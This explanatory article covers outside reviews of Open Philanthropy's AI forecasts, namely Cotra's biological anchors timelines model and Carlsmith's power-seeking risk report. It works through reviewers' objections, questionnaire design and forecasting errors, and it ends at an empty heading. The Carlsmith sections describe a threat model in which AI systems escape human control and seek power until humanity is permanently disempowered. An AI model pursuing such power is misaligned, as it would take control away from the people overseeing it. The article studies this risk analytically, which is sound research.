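# Commissioned external reviews of AI risk and timelines reports

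## What is a commissioned external review of an AI report?

A commissioned external review is a critique of a research report, written by an outsider at the request of the report's publisher. The publisher sends out a draft, sometimes with a list of questions, and later posts the reviewer's comments beside the report, often with the author's replies. Some reviewers sign their comments and others stay anonymous. The term covers both paid and unpaid critiques.

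The best-known examples in the study of AI come from Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that began publishing long reports around 2020 on when very powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. It commissioned these reviews before changing its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Forecasts of this kind are hard to check because the events lie years or decades away and no profession studies them as a whole. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made this point about the organisation's own work in *AI Timelines* (September 2021). He noted that comparing an AI system with a brain takes some neuroscience and some machine learning, that the odds of a sudden surge in economic growth are a question for economists, and that no job or credential makes anyone an expert on the combined question. Open Philanthropy therefore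 matched reviewers to reports. Machine learning researchers reviewed the forecast of AI's arrival that started from the human brain, economists reviewed a report on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability and uncertainty reviewed a forecast that used very little information about AI. Each reviewer was an expert on part of an argument and had to judge the rest much as any careful reader would.

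### Peer review, contests and uninvited critics

In journal peer review, an editor picks the referees, who usually stay anonymous to the author, and uses their reports to accept the paper, return it for changes or reject it. Readers seldom see those reports. In commissioned reviews of the Open Philanthropy kind, the public could read the actual objections, but the authors put their drafts online themselves, so neither the reviewers nor an editor could hold a paper back until it was fixed. The Unjournal, a project that wants to replace the traditional journal system, attributes that system's survival to a collective action problem: researchers and universities find it risky to leave on their own. A funder with its own website and no need for journal publications does not face that risk. In a prize contest, anyone may enter and the organiser pays for results, so the critics select themselves.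 Open Philanthropy also used this form, with an AI Worldviews Contest that Coefficient Giving's blog dates to March 2023. A commission can reach a busy professor who would never enter a contest, but it also lets the publisher decide whose criticism to seek.

The forms can overlap. Jennifer Lin was one of the outside reviewers of Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast of AI's arrival. *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (Lin, 2022) mentions that the review later won a prize in a criticism contest.

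Uninvited criticism sometimes gets results as well. Simon and Vasco wrote *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique of Karnofsky's article, for a challenge set up by another organisation, Training for Good ("red-teaming" means attacking a plan or argument to find its weak points). They judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the Open Philanthropy reports behind his forecast, though they looked only at who the reviewers were and did not analyse the reviews. An earlier version of their critique had recommended that Karnofsky either mention the reviews of a report on past AI predictions or explain why there were none. He added a note that nobody had reviewed it. The correction is small, but readers can trace it to the criticism that prompted it, which they often can't do with invited criticism.

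### Why a funder wrote such reports

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it had directed more than $4 billion by the time it was renamed, to causes ranging from global health and animal welfare to AI safety. It recommended over $200 million in grants in 2020 (Karnofsky, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*).

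A funder that divides money between malaria and AI safety has to take some position on how soon AI might change the world, even if it never writes that position down. The project to write such positions down was called "worldview investigations". In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky described a plan to identify the debatable views that most influenced the choice of causes, study the arguments on both sides intensively, and produce documents that outsiders could understand and criticise. He gave the example of the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. He wanted to expose views like this to "maximal critical scrutiny", and said he would count it a major benefit if either the funder or its critics changed their minds.

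The work went more slowly than he had hoped. Analysts had to learn the basics of several literatures without becoming expert in any, and the team dropped its other AI questions to focus on whether transformative AI might arrive within a couple of decades. In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, Muehlhauser (2022) counted about 1,185 pages across the five main reports on AI's arrival, compared with about 90 for the later report on AI risk. He also advised would-be authors to aim for a bottom-line number, "even though it's unjustified in many ways and will be revised later", so the numbers that reviewers attacked were meant to be provisional.

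Karnofsky recalled that he and his colleagues had first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but could not state their case clearly enough to give anyone a fair chance to refute it. So they wrote the reports, and then commissioned reviews of them.

Cotra and Carlsmith, who wrote the two best-known reports, each presented a draft as personal work. In *Draft report on AI timelines* Cotra asked readers not to share her charts widely, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". By October 2024 Open Philanthropy was introducing a list of its staff's writings on AI with the remark that it had no institutional view. That disclaimer is fair to colleagues who disagreed, but the reports still influenced Karnofsky, who ran the organisation. He based his own published forecast largely on them and said that their purpose was to inform grants. *Contradict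 my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a later forum post, goes much further and claims that badly mistaken estimates of AI's arrival and danger controlled the funding. Whether or not that is true, a reviewer who persuaded an author had not necessarily persuaded the people who approved grants.

### The two central reports

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft of her biological anchors report on 18 September 2020. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked for feedback from readers of LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. She estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system able to do the hardest and most consequential work that people do, using brains and evolution to estimate how much computation the training would need. Her median estimate was about 2050. Simon and Vasco cite the report's best guess as an 18% chance by 2036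 and 80% by 2100, and say Cotra considered anything from about 2% to about 45% defensible for 2036. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, remembered the 2036 figure as roughly 15%, a small difference compared with that range.

Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, finished *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) in April 2021. The report asked how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems pursuing objectives their makers did not intend will escape human control and seek power until they permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability and arrived at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He called the original figure "highly-unstable" and said he mainly hoped to set out the arguments in a form that people could productively dispute.

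### The terms the reviewers argued in

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra defined it as AI that would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The richest economies have grown at about 2% a year since 1900. Karnofsky used a looser definition, AI that could bring about a "qualitatively different future", and Simon and Vasco objected that a forecast in those terms would be hard to check. Loose definitions also matter for reviews, because two people who disagree about a date may have different events in mind.

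Timelines are forecasts of when a given level of AI will exist. Careful authors spread their probability over many years instead of naming one. A median of 2050 means the author thinks that level of AI is as likely to arrive before 2050 as to arrive later or never. The author may still see a serious chance that it arrives in the 2030s.

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Extinction is the obvious case, but Carlsmith is also concerned about a future where people survive and have lost all say over what happens to them. He made it a separate premise that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe.

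A credence is a person's own probability for a claim. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but nobody has a record of past worlds in which advanced AI arrived. When Carlsmith wrote 5%, he was reporting how strongly he believed a claim after weighing the arguments. A reviewer cannot refute such a number with a measurement, but can show that an argument behind it fails, point to a consideration the author missed, or give a different number with reasons. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified.

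A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose a town is thinking about a new bridge. There is a 50% chance that the council will fund it, and if the council does, a 40% chance that the builders will finish within two years. The chance of a finished bridge in two years is then

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%.

The 40% applies only if the money comes through. Someone who forgets this may enter their overall estimate for a finished bridge in two years, perhaps 20%, as the second number. They would then get 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, which counts the doubt about funding twice. The method is useful in a review because it shows where people disagree. If a reviewer accepts the 50% but trusts the builders more and says 80%, their overall estimate is 40%, and both sides can see that they disagree only about the builders. Carlsmith's argument works the same way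 with more steps, and the probability of each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true.

### What to ask of a published review

A reader of these reviews should first check who picked the reviewers. Open Philanthropy picked its own reviewers. If Karnofsky's account of the project is right, it had a reason to want strong critics, but it was also a major funder in a small field. He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was "small, homogeneous and insular", and acknowledged that the people best able to refute the case might have found it too silly to engage with.

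The publisher's instructions to reviewers matter just as much. Reviewers asked for general comments tend to write about whatever interests them most. If the publisher instead asks for a probability on each step of the argument, the answers can be compared, but every reviewer has to adopt the report's way of dividing up the problem, which may itself be what needs criticism.

Some commissioned reviews are not public. Neuroscientists reviewed Carlsmith's earlier report on the brain's computing power before Open Philanthropy had a process for publishing reviews, so readers have notes from more than 20 conversations with experts but not the reviews themselves. An academic economist reviewed the power-seeking report but declined to make the comments public alongside the others. The unpublished comments were not necessarily damaging, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were favorable or critical.

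The effect of a review is the hardest thing to establish about it. Karnofsky wrote that his broader thesis, that this could be the most important century in history, seemed to have survived the reviews, and that he believed it more strongly after all the investigation. But he was judging criticism of his own thesis, from reviewers his own organisation had chosen. Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in the year after he published, but he gave no cause in his note on the increase, and AI also advanced that year. To credit reviewers with a change, one has to find the objection, the author's answer to it, and a passage or number that changed as a result.

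## Did reviewers find the main errors in the biological anchors report?

Reviewers mostly missed the main errors in the biological anchors report. Cotra's worst error, which greatly affected her forecast, was her estimate of how fast researchers would learn to train AI systems with less computation. The two best-known reviews concentrated on other parts of her model. Several uninvited critics did question the estimate, and Cotra had expressed doubts about it herself.

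### From the brain to a date

Cotra measured computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), the single additions and multiplications a computer performs. The blogger Scott Alexander explained her model in *Biological Anchors* (2022), also starting with the brain. Carlsmith's earlier report had estimated the brain's computing power at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each carries a signal about once a second, and handling one signal takes about one FLOP. This gives a rough total of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range. Cotra assumed that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution, so she multiplied by ten and estimated that the AI system in her model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

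Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Cotra inferred a network with about 10¹⁵ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had about 10¹¹. She estimated a base of 10³⁰ FLOP from measurements of how training computation grows with network size, and scaled it up according to the task's "horizon", meaning how long the system must act before it can tell whether it acted well. That takes a second at a slot machine but might take ten years for someone starting a company. She did not know which horizon the most consequential work requires, so she treated minutes, hours and years as separate cases.

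Three more anchors are also based on biology. One is the 10²⁴ FLOP a brain performs while growing up, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for roughly 10⁹ seconds. For another, evolution, Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since animals first had neurons by the 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and by 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal. She used a nematode worm's figure for every animal because larger animals hardly change the total. The third, the genome anchor, assumes a long horizon and a network with only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, to match the amount of information in the human genome.

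| Anchor | Basis | Training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
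| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal nervous systems have ever computed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgment of how plausible each anchor is, and they add up to 90%. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, she kept the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

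None of this gives a date yet. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more money than exists. Cotra therefore forecast three trends that would bring the cost within reach:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of the largest economy's output.
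- Algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training, halves the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

In 2030, for example, spending would have grown to about $5.7 billion. The price of compute would have halved four times since 2020, so a dollar would buy 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the full budget about 9 × 10²⁷. If algorithms had also improved sixteenfold, that run would be equivalent to about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is far more than the lifetime anchor requires, but the short-horizon anchor requires about seven times as much.

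In the full model, Cotra replaced the round numbers for each anchor with wide ranges and calculated the chance, for each year, that somebody could afford the training. Alexander reports the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 18% for 2036 and the median of about 2050 are both consistent with those figures.

Cotra published a spreadsheet so that readers could try their own assumptions. Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed economic growth and the fall in prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but some of his changes pushed the date later and others pushed it earlier, so they partly offset each other. A reader who did the same could easily conclude from the small shift that no single input mattered much.

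### Who reviewed it, and when

The report was worth checking because it influenced people's timelines. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites a March 2023 survey in which the report ranked second among the sources people relied on for their timelines, behind only their own reasoning.

Open Philanthropy kept a public folder of reviews of the report. David Roodman wrote one of them in April 2020, five months before Cotra posted her draft, but the post announcing it did not appear until 14 September 2022, according to the discussion page of the *Draft report on AI timelines*.

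Roodman probably worked at Open Philanthropy when he reviewed the report. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *If the US put fewer people in prison, would crime go up*, introduced him as a senior advisor there, and an Open Philanthropy newsletter still called him one years later and listed his work under staff writing. No source confirms his position in April 2020 itself, but it would be strange if he had left and come back. Cotra also recalled posting the draft after an internal review process, which fits the timing of his review. His review is better described as a colleague's criticism that Open Philanthropy later published than as a commissioned external review.

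Jennifer Lin, who had worked in theoretical physics and then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote her review in April 2022, when the draft had been public for a year and a half. She did not write it to win a prize, because *Announcing a contest* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022) opened the competition only on 1 June. The judges later gave it one of the top awards, worth $20,000, from among 341 entries. Lin had called it an "external review", which suggests that Open Philanthropy asked for it, but it is unclear who approached her and with what instructions.

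No common questionnaire is known for these reviewers like the one Open Philanthropy later used for the power-seeking report. Roodman and Lin read the work two years apart, and each seems to have chosen what to write about. The work was also unfinished. In the *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that she had concentrated on the framework's structure, that her numbers were "very much in flux", and that she had not yet fully incorporated some feedback.

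### Averaging anchors that contradict each other

Roodman mainly criticized how Cotra combined her anchors. She took a weighted average of their probability distributions, even though the anchors contradict one another. Roodman called this ecumenical, and found it humble and practical but wasteful of information. He argued that all the anchors in principle measure the same thing, and that someone with several uncertain measurements of one quantity should multiply the distributions together and rescale the result to add up to 100%.

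The two methods can give very different answers. In a simple example, there are only two anchors, with equal weight. One is centred on 10³⁰ FLOP and the other on 10³⁶, and each is a normal distribution (a bell curve) over the exponent, with a standard deviation of 2.

Averaging gives

mean = (30 + 36) / 2 = 33

variance = 2² + 3² = 13, so the standard deviation is √13, or about 3.6.

The 2² is the uncertainty within each anchor, and the 3² comes from the distance between each anchor and the overall mean. The resulting curve has two humps, near 30 and 36.

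Multiplying gives

1 / variance = 1/2² + 1/2² = 1/2, so the variance is 2 and the standard deviation about 1.4

mean = 33.

The combined estimate has one narrow hump at 33, which is 1.5 standard deviations from the centre of each anchor. Roodman admitted that it is weird for the combined estimate to "pop up in the no-man's-land" between the originals. He explained that 33 is the least unlikely value given all the information in the anchors.

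Averaging and multiplying both give a median of 10³³ FLOP, but averaging leaves a 25% chance that 10³⁰ FLOP or less will be enough for training, while multiplying cuts that chance to under 2%.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative AI will be like. Combining them should therefore not produce a confident estimate near the middle, as combining several measurements of one quantity might. The objection is convincing for the horizon anchors, since short-horizon and long-horizon training cannot both describe the first system that works. The evolution anchor does not fit well as either a rival hypothesis or another measurement of the same quantity. Cotra made no allowance for engineers searching more efficiently than evolution did, and treated the number as a soft upper limit.

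Roodman wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way of reconciling the frameworks, not to multiply mechanically. He suggested modeling training on two levels. A single network learns on the lower level, as an animal does while it matures, and researchers try out different designs on the upper level, much as evolution did. Each trial requires a complete run of the lower level. The public draft still averaged the anchors five months later, so his objection did not change the method. Simply multiplying would have lowered the forecast's probability of early arrival, which was already too low by today's standards.

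### Whether scaling and searching would work at all

Lin questioned two assumptions behind the report's estimates. One was that the AI designs of the time would produce transformative AI if developers made them large enough. Cotra had given an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 techniques would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, but Lin thought the grounds for this were weaker than they looked.

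Part of Lin's argument concerned the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough network of the simplest kind can imitate practically any function. But training may never find that network. Lin used a theory of what such networks learn in practice to argue that they do only a limited form of curve fitting and have no working memory while they compute an answer. A reader replied that other kinds of network do have memory. Lin agreed, and said she had never claimed to prove that those could not scale. She had wanted to rebut a bad argument for optimism and give an example of how someone might test the question properly.

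Her other objection was to the evolution anchor. Cotra needed it as an upper bound because, if every cleverer method failed, researchers could in principle repeat evolution's search, and 10⁴¹ FLOP should be enough. But a search needs a space of candidates. If researchers define that space too narrowly, it may not contain any algorithm capable of general intelligence, and if they define it too broadly, they could use up 10⁴¹ FLOP and find nothing. Evolution searched among genomes that build animals in a physical world, and Lin pointed out that nobody knows how to specify an equivalent space for algorithms. Without one, the evolution anchor is no longer a reliable upper bound.

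Lin doubted that researchers could get the same result as evolution by using the same amount of computation, which is a more fundamental objection than disputing the size of the estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt, who worked on the evolution anchor part-time for two months in 2023, estimated an upper limit on evolution's computation from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They converted the energy into computation at the efficiency of a human brain or a human body and got between 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, less than a factor of ten below Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹. Their result makes Cotra's figure look reasonable as an estimate of the computation evolution performed, but it doesn't address Lin's objection.

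It is unclear how much Lin's doubts should change a forecast. One reader described the disagreement as a clash of intuitions. His impression was that Lin put the chance of some missing ingredient in the brain at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%, though neither gave these figures. He thought even 5% was generous. The contest judges admired the review but complained that it exposed gaps in the argument without helping anyone who had to form a view in the meantime.

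So far the evidence favours Cotra on scaling. In his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), Alexander attributes most of the improvement since 2020 to more computation and finds that the trends have mostly held. Lin could still be right about the last stretch. But her objections were reasons to expect transformative AI later than Cotra did, or to be less sure that it would come at all, and informed opinion has moved the other way.

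### What Cotra changed in 2022

Cotra does not seem to have published a reply to either review, but she did revise her forecast in a two-year update. She moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She also gave a 15% probability of arrival by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was that she had reconsidered what an AI system would need to do. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon produce better ones. In her simplified example, human researchers need ten more years to build an AI scientist, but AI systems that speed up their field tenfold would cut that to one year. Automating one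 field should take a smaller model than automating them all, and she thought AI research was unusually well suited to training with short horizons.

That also removed her main argument for long horizons. She had assumed that a transformative system must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would be slow and expensive. She still saw little evidence that anyone could train that ability cheaply, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need it. She also gave explicit weight to a new anchor, roughly the cost of scaling up a language model to the size of a brain.

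Some of Cotra's changes were corrections. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. She had also extended trends in chips and algorithms as straight lines without much thought, and now expected progress to speed up as companies invested more. Other evidence suggested longer timelines. A new result on training language models suggested that a network of a given size needs more data than she had assumed, and companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products.

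She also thanks Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo for discussions and Tom Davidson for research, but she does not thank Roodman or Lin. They may have influenced her in ways she did not mention, but there is no visible link between their objections and her new numbers.

The public comments had at least a small effect. One reader noticed that Cotra's revised probabilities rose by about 10 points before 2026, by only 5 between 2026 and 2030, and by 20 in the six years after that, which is an odd pattern for a forecast. Cotra conceded that her number for 2026 looked a bit too high. She also said that for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she assumed that most economists and machine learning researchers would have called them too short. She admitted being less curious about their objections than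 she thought she should be.

### The input that failed

Nobody can score the forecast yet, because the world economy is not growing by 20–30% a year, but the inputs are easier to check. Alexander's retrospective relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Crox graded Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development and moves the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to the original.

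Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computation, which is impressive because billion-dollar training runs seemed outlandish in 2020. They badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting training to become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is 200%, a tripling. They also made the smaller mistake of ignoring the growing length of training runs. Effective computation, which counts both hardware and better methods, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they expected.

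On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of that gap. The gap also compounds, so after five years of growth at 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6, developers have about 230 times as much effective computation as the model predicted. Cotra's tenfold error about 2020 prices was a one-time error, equal to less than two years of growth at the rate she expected.

Cotra's estimate rested mainly on one paper, by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the performance of the oldest. The newest needed 44 times less, so the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra knew of one other systematic study but did not examine it in detail. Christiano, who was helping her with the report, told her that its results were consistent with a halving every 13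 to 36 months.

She then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. She reasoned that researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow test but not to a transformative system that does not exist yet, and that such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These arguments were sensible, but they moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Even without the adjustment, the forecast would have been too slow, because a halving every 16 months means a 1.7-fold improvement each year, still far below threefold. The larger problem was her choice of evidence. Matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task, and later research found that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks, where people have already made the obvious gains, than on tasks at the frontier.

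When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the date came out at 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the model's structure was sound and one input was wrong. He may well be right, but the new date only matches what forecasters currently believe, which is weaker evidence than matching an actual event. The main error may also have been in Cotra's distribution for the computation required. One forum critic replaced that distribution with one they found more reasonable, kept her growth rates, and also got a median of about 2030. Growth rates can be measured today, but nobody will know how much computation is required until somebody builds the system.

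Alexander plays down that second possibility. He thinks the shortest horizon is already ruled out, because AI systems can handle tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed anything. He also thinks a horizon of years is unnecessary, because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces. He says the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. That is true of the median, as in the worked example above, but not of the chance of early arrival. In the model, the probability of arrival by the dates many forecasters now consider most likely was less than 10%.

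### Who had questioned it

Cotra was the first to flag the report's treatment of algorithmic progress as a weak point, which gave reviewers a strong hint about where to look. She wrote in the report, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and said she had spent less time on this than on any other main component. She also said there was "massive room for judgment" in her adjustment and that some readers would want to change it in the opposite direction.

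The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist mainly argued that the whole model is an elaborate way of assuming that computers will keep getting cheaper, an argument Alexander rejects. In passing, nostalgebraist also quoted Cotra's admission, pointed out that her forecast of algorithmic progress came from a single paper on image classifiers, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. He had identified the faulty input but didn't say whether the forecast was too fast or too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model understated uncertainty because it used fixed values for the pace of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices instead of ranges that change over time. Hobbhahn's correction is useful, though less impressive because he had two more years of data than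 Cotra.

In 2022, a reader of Cotra's update asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since he had heard that newer data suggested one year. A paper published that year estimated that the computing power needed for image recognition halved about every nine months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the most famous uninvited critique and identified a different problem. He rejected forecasting AI from biology altogether, and expected AI sooner because people would probably discover a new approach that made the calculation irrelevant. Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he used the report as one tool for thinking about timelines, and that comparing it with failed past forecasts did little to undermine it. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but Alexander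 thinks Yudkowsky's reason has held up less well. Alexander sees no such new approach so far, and he considers the models that arrived in 2024, which spend longer computing each answer, a smaller change than Yudkowsky had in mind.

Alexander does not discuss Roodman, Lin, or a critique that Matthew Barnett posted in February 2022. Roodman's main objection was about combining the anchors, and Lin's were about scaling and search. All three objections were serious and concerned the structure of the argument, where Cotra had done most of her own work. Individually, the uninvited critics were no better at finding errors than the commissioned reviewers, since Yudkowsky missed the faulty input and nostalgebraist mentioned it only in passing. But there were more of them, and most had later evidence to draw on.

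Asking reviewers for a number on every input would at least have made each of them look at algorithmic progress, but it might not have improved the forecast. In the summer of 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, predicted several quantities that correspond to Cotra's inputs. They were probably more accurate than Cotra on algorithmic progress, but they expected so little growth in spending that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, cost more than they predicted for the most expensive training run of 2024. Substituting their answers for hers moved the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090.

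## How were reviewers of the power-seeking report chosen and questioned?

For the power-seeking report, Open Philanthropy sought out people who thought Carlsmith was too worried about AI and others who thought he was not worried enough. It gave all the reviewers the same questionnaire, which asked for a probability on every premise. An obvious weakness is that reviewers had read Carlsmith's probabilities before they gave their own. Outsiders can also learn little about the reviewers' ties to the funder.

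### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems. The reviewers' form, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gives such a system three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
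- Strategic awareness: its model is reasonably accurate about what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

A chess program plans, but it models only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith also meant to exclude an "oracle" that can write plans but doesn't use them to pursue objectives. He measured capability against the world of 2021, so an APS system might gain little power if everyone else's defences had improved by the time it was built.

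The six premises all concern what happens by 2070, and the credences are conditional, as in the bridge example.

| Premise | Claim | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
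| High-impact failures | Some APS systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

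The form defines "incentives" broadly. If people want tables, and flammable tables are the most efficient kind to make, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. Likewise, there are incentives to build an AI that understands power if building one is the most efficient way to get useful work done, even if nobody wants such an AI.

The alignment premise is a comparison, so it can be true even if safe systems are possible. A system counts as safe if it never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters, even if it might do so in others.

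Carlsmith said he would adjust the 5% upward to cover catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises. He also gave low-end and high-end estimates of about 0.1% and about 40%. Eight of the twelve reviewers with published numbers fell within that range.

### What the form asked

The form had 20 questions. The first few were general questions about whether the project made sense, what its key argument was, and whether the report was convincing. For each premise, reviewers then read a short summary of Carlsmith's reasoning, commented on it and gave a rough probability. Near the end, they saw his six credences listed together and were asked whether any looked unreasonable, then for their own overall probability. The last two questions asked for permission to publish the answers and the reviewer's name.

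Open Philanthropy told reviewers that it wanted only a loose sense of their views, but that even rough numbers were better than words like "plausible". A footnote explained how to estimate a probability by comparing bets. For example, someone who thinks Kanye West has less than a 10% chance of becoming the next president would rather be offered $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than $10,000 if West wins. Few people, though, can tell the difference between, say, 60% and 65% this way.

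Reviewers emailed their answers to a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, who planned to share them with Carlsmith by default so that he could improve the next version. They could send the staff member private remarks in a separate email. Reviewers who wanted to comment on the draft itself made their own copies, which would have kept their notes separate from other reviewers'. Carlsmith was available by email or for a call while they read. That probably kept some of them from criticizing claims he had not made, but it also gave him a chance to persuade them before they gave a numerical estimate.

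Carlsmith then inserted replies beneath the passages they answered. This lets a reader see each objection with its answer, which is more useful than a general response letter at the end. The drawback is that the author usually has the last word in the completed forms. For example, when Garfinkel summarised the report's argument, Carlsmith approved the summary but said it described planning more specifically than he had in mind. The two disagreed about planning through much of the form. Garfinkel later wrote in the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that they still did not understand each other on it.

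Nate Soares published his criticisms separately in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which includes Carlsmith's replies and Rob Bensinger's summaries of some of Soares's answers to those replies.

### Where the questions did not fit

Some reviewers struggled to think in the form's categories. Garfinkel found it hard to separate the fourth premise from the fifth. He didn't know what $1 trillion of damage should look like. It could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a policy that slows growth, and some of these would involve more frightening kinds of misalignment than others. He would have preferred to skip the premise and estimate the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed there was some ambiguity.

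Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, his completed copy of the form, found the steps from the third premise on less useful because they did not separate subtly misaligned systems from catastrophically misaligned ones. For disempowerment, he mostly counted only the catastrophic kind, and he warned that his next answer would have been lower if he had also counted the subtle kind. His 20% for disempowerment and Carlsmith's 40% are therefore answers to somewhat different questions.

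The reviewer table is also incomplete and ambiguous in places. Soares gave a single probability covering several of the later premises. One anonymous reviewer's answer on timelines could mean either more than 99% or more than 0.99%, and the table still listed both readings after Levinstein's review was added in July 2023.

The form also asked for the overall probability last, so a reviewer could calculate it by multiplying the six earlier answers. Garfinkel did this and got 0.4%. He later said the result surprised him and he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. If the form had asked for an overall estimate first, readers would have both his initial estimate and the calculated one.

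In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland (2022) objected to the report's overall framing. Carlsmith asked how the world might fail to avoid a catastrophe, whereas Lifland would rather have asked how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He suspected that the report's framing pushed Carlsmith, the reviewers and the readers toward low estimates. The reviewers' questionnaire was built on the same six premises as the report, so it is a poor test of that suspicion.

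### Who received it

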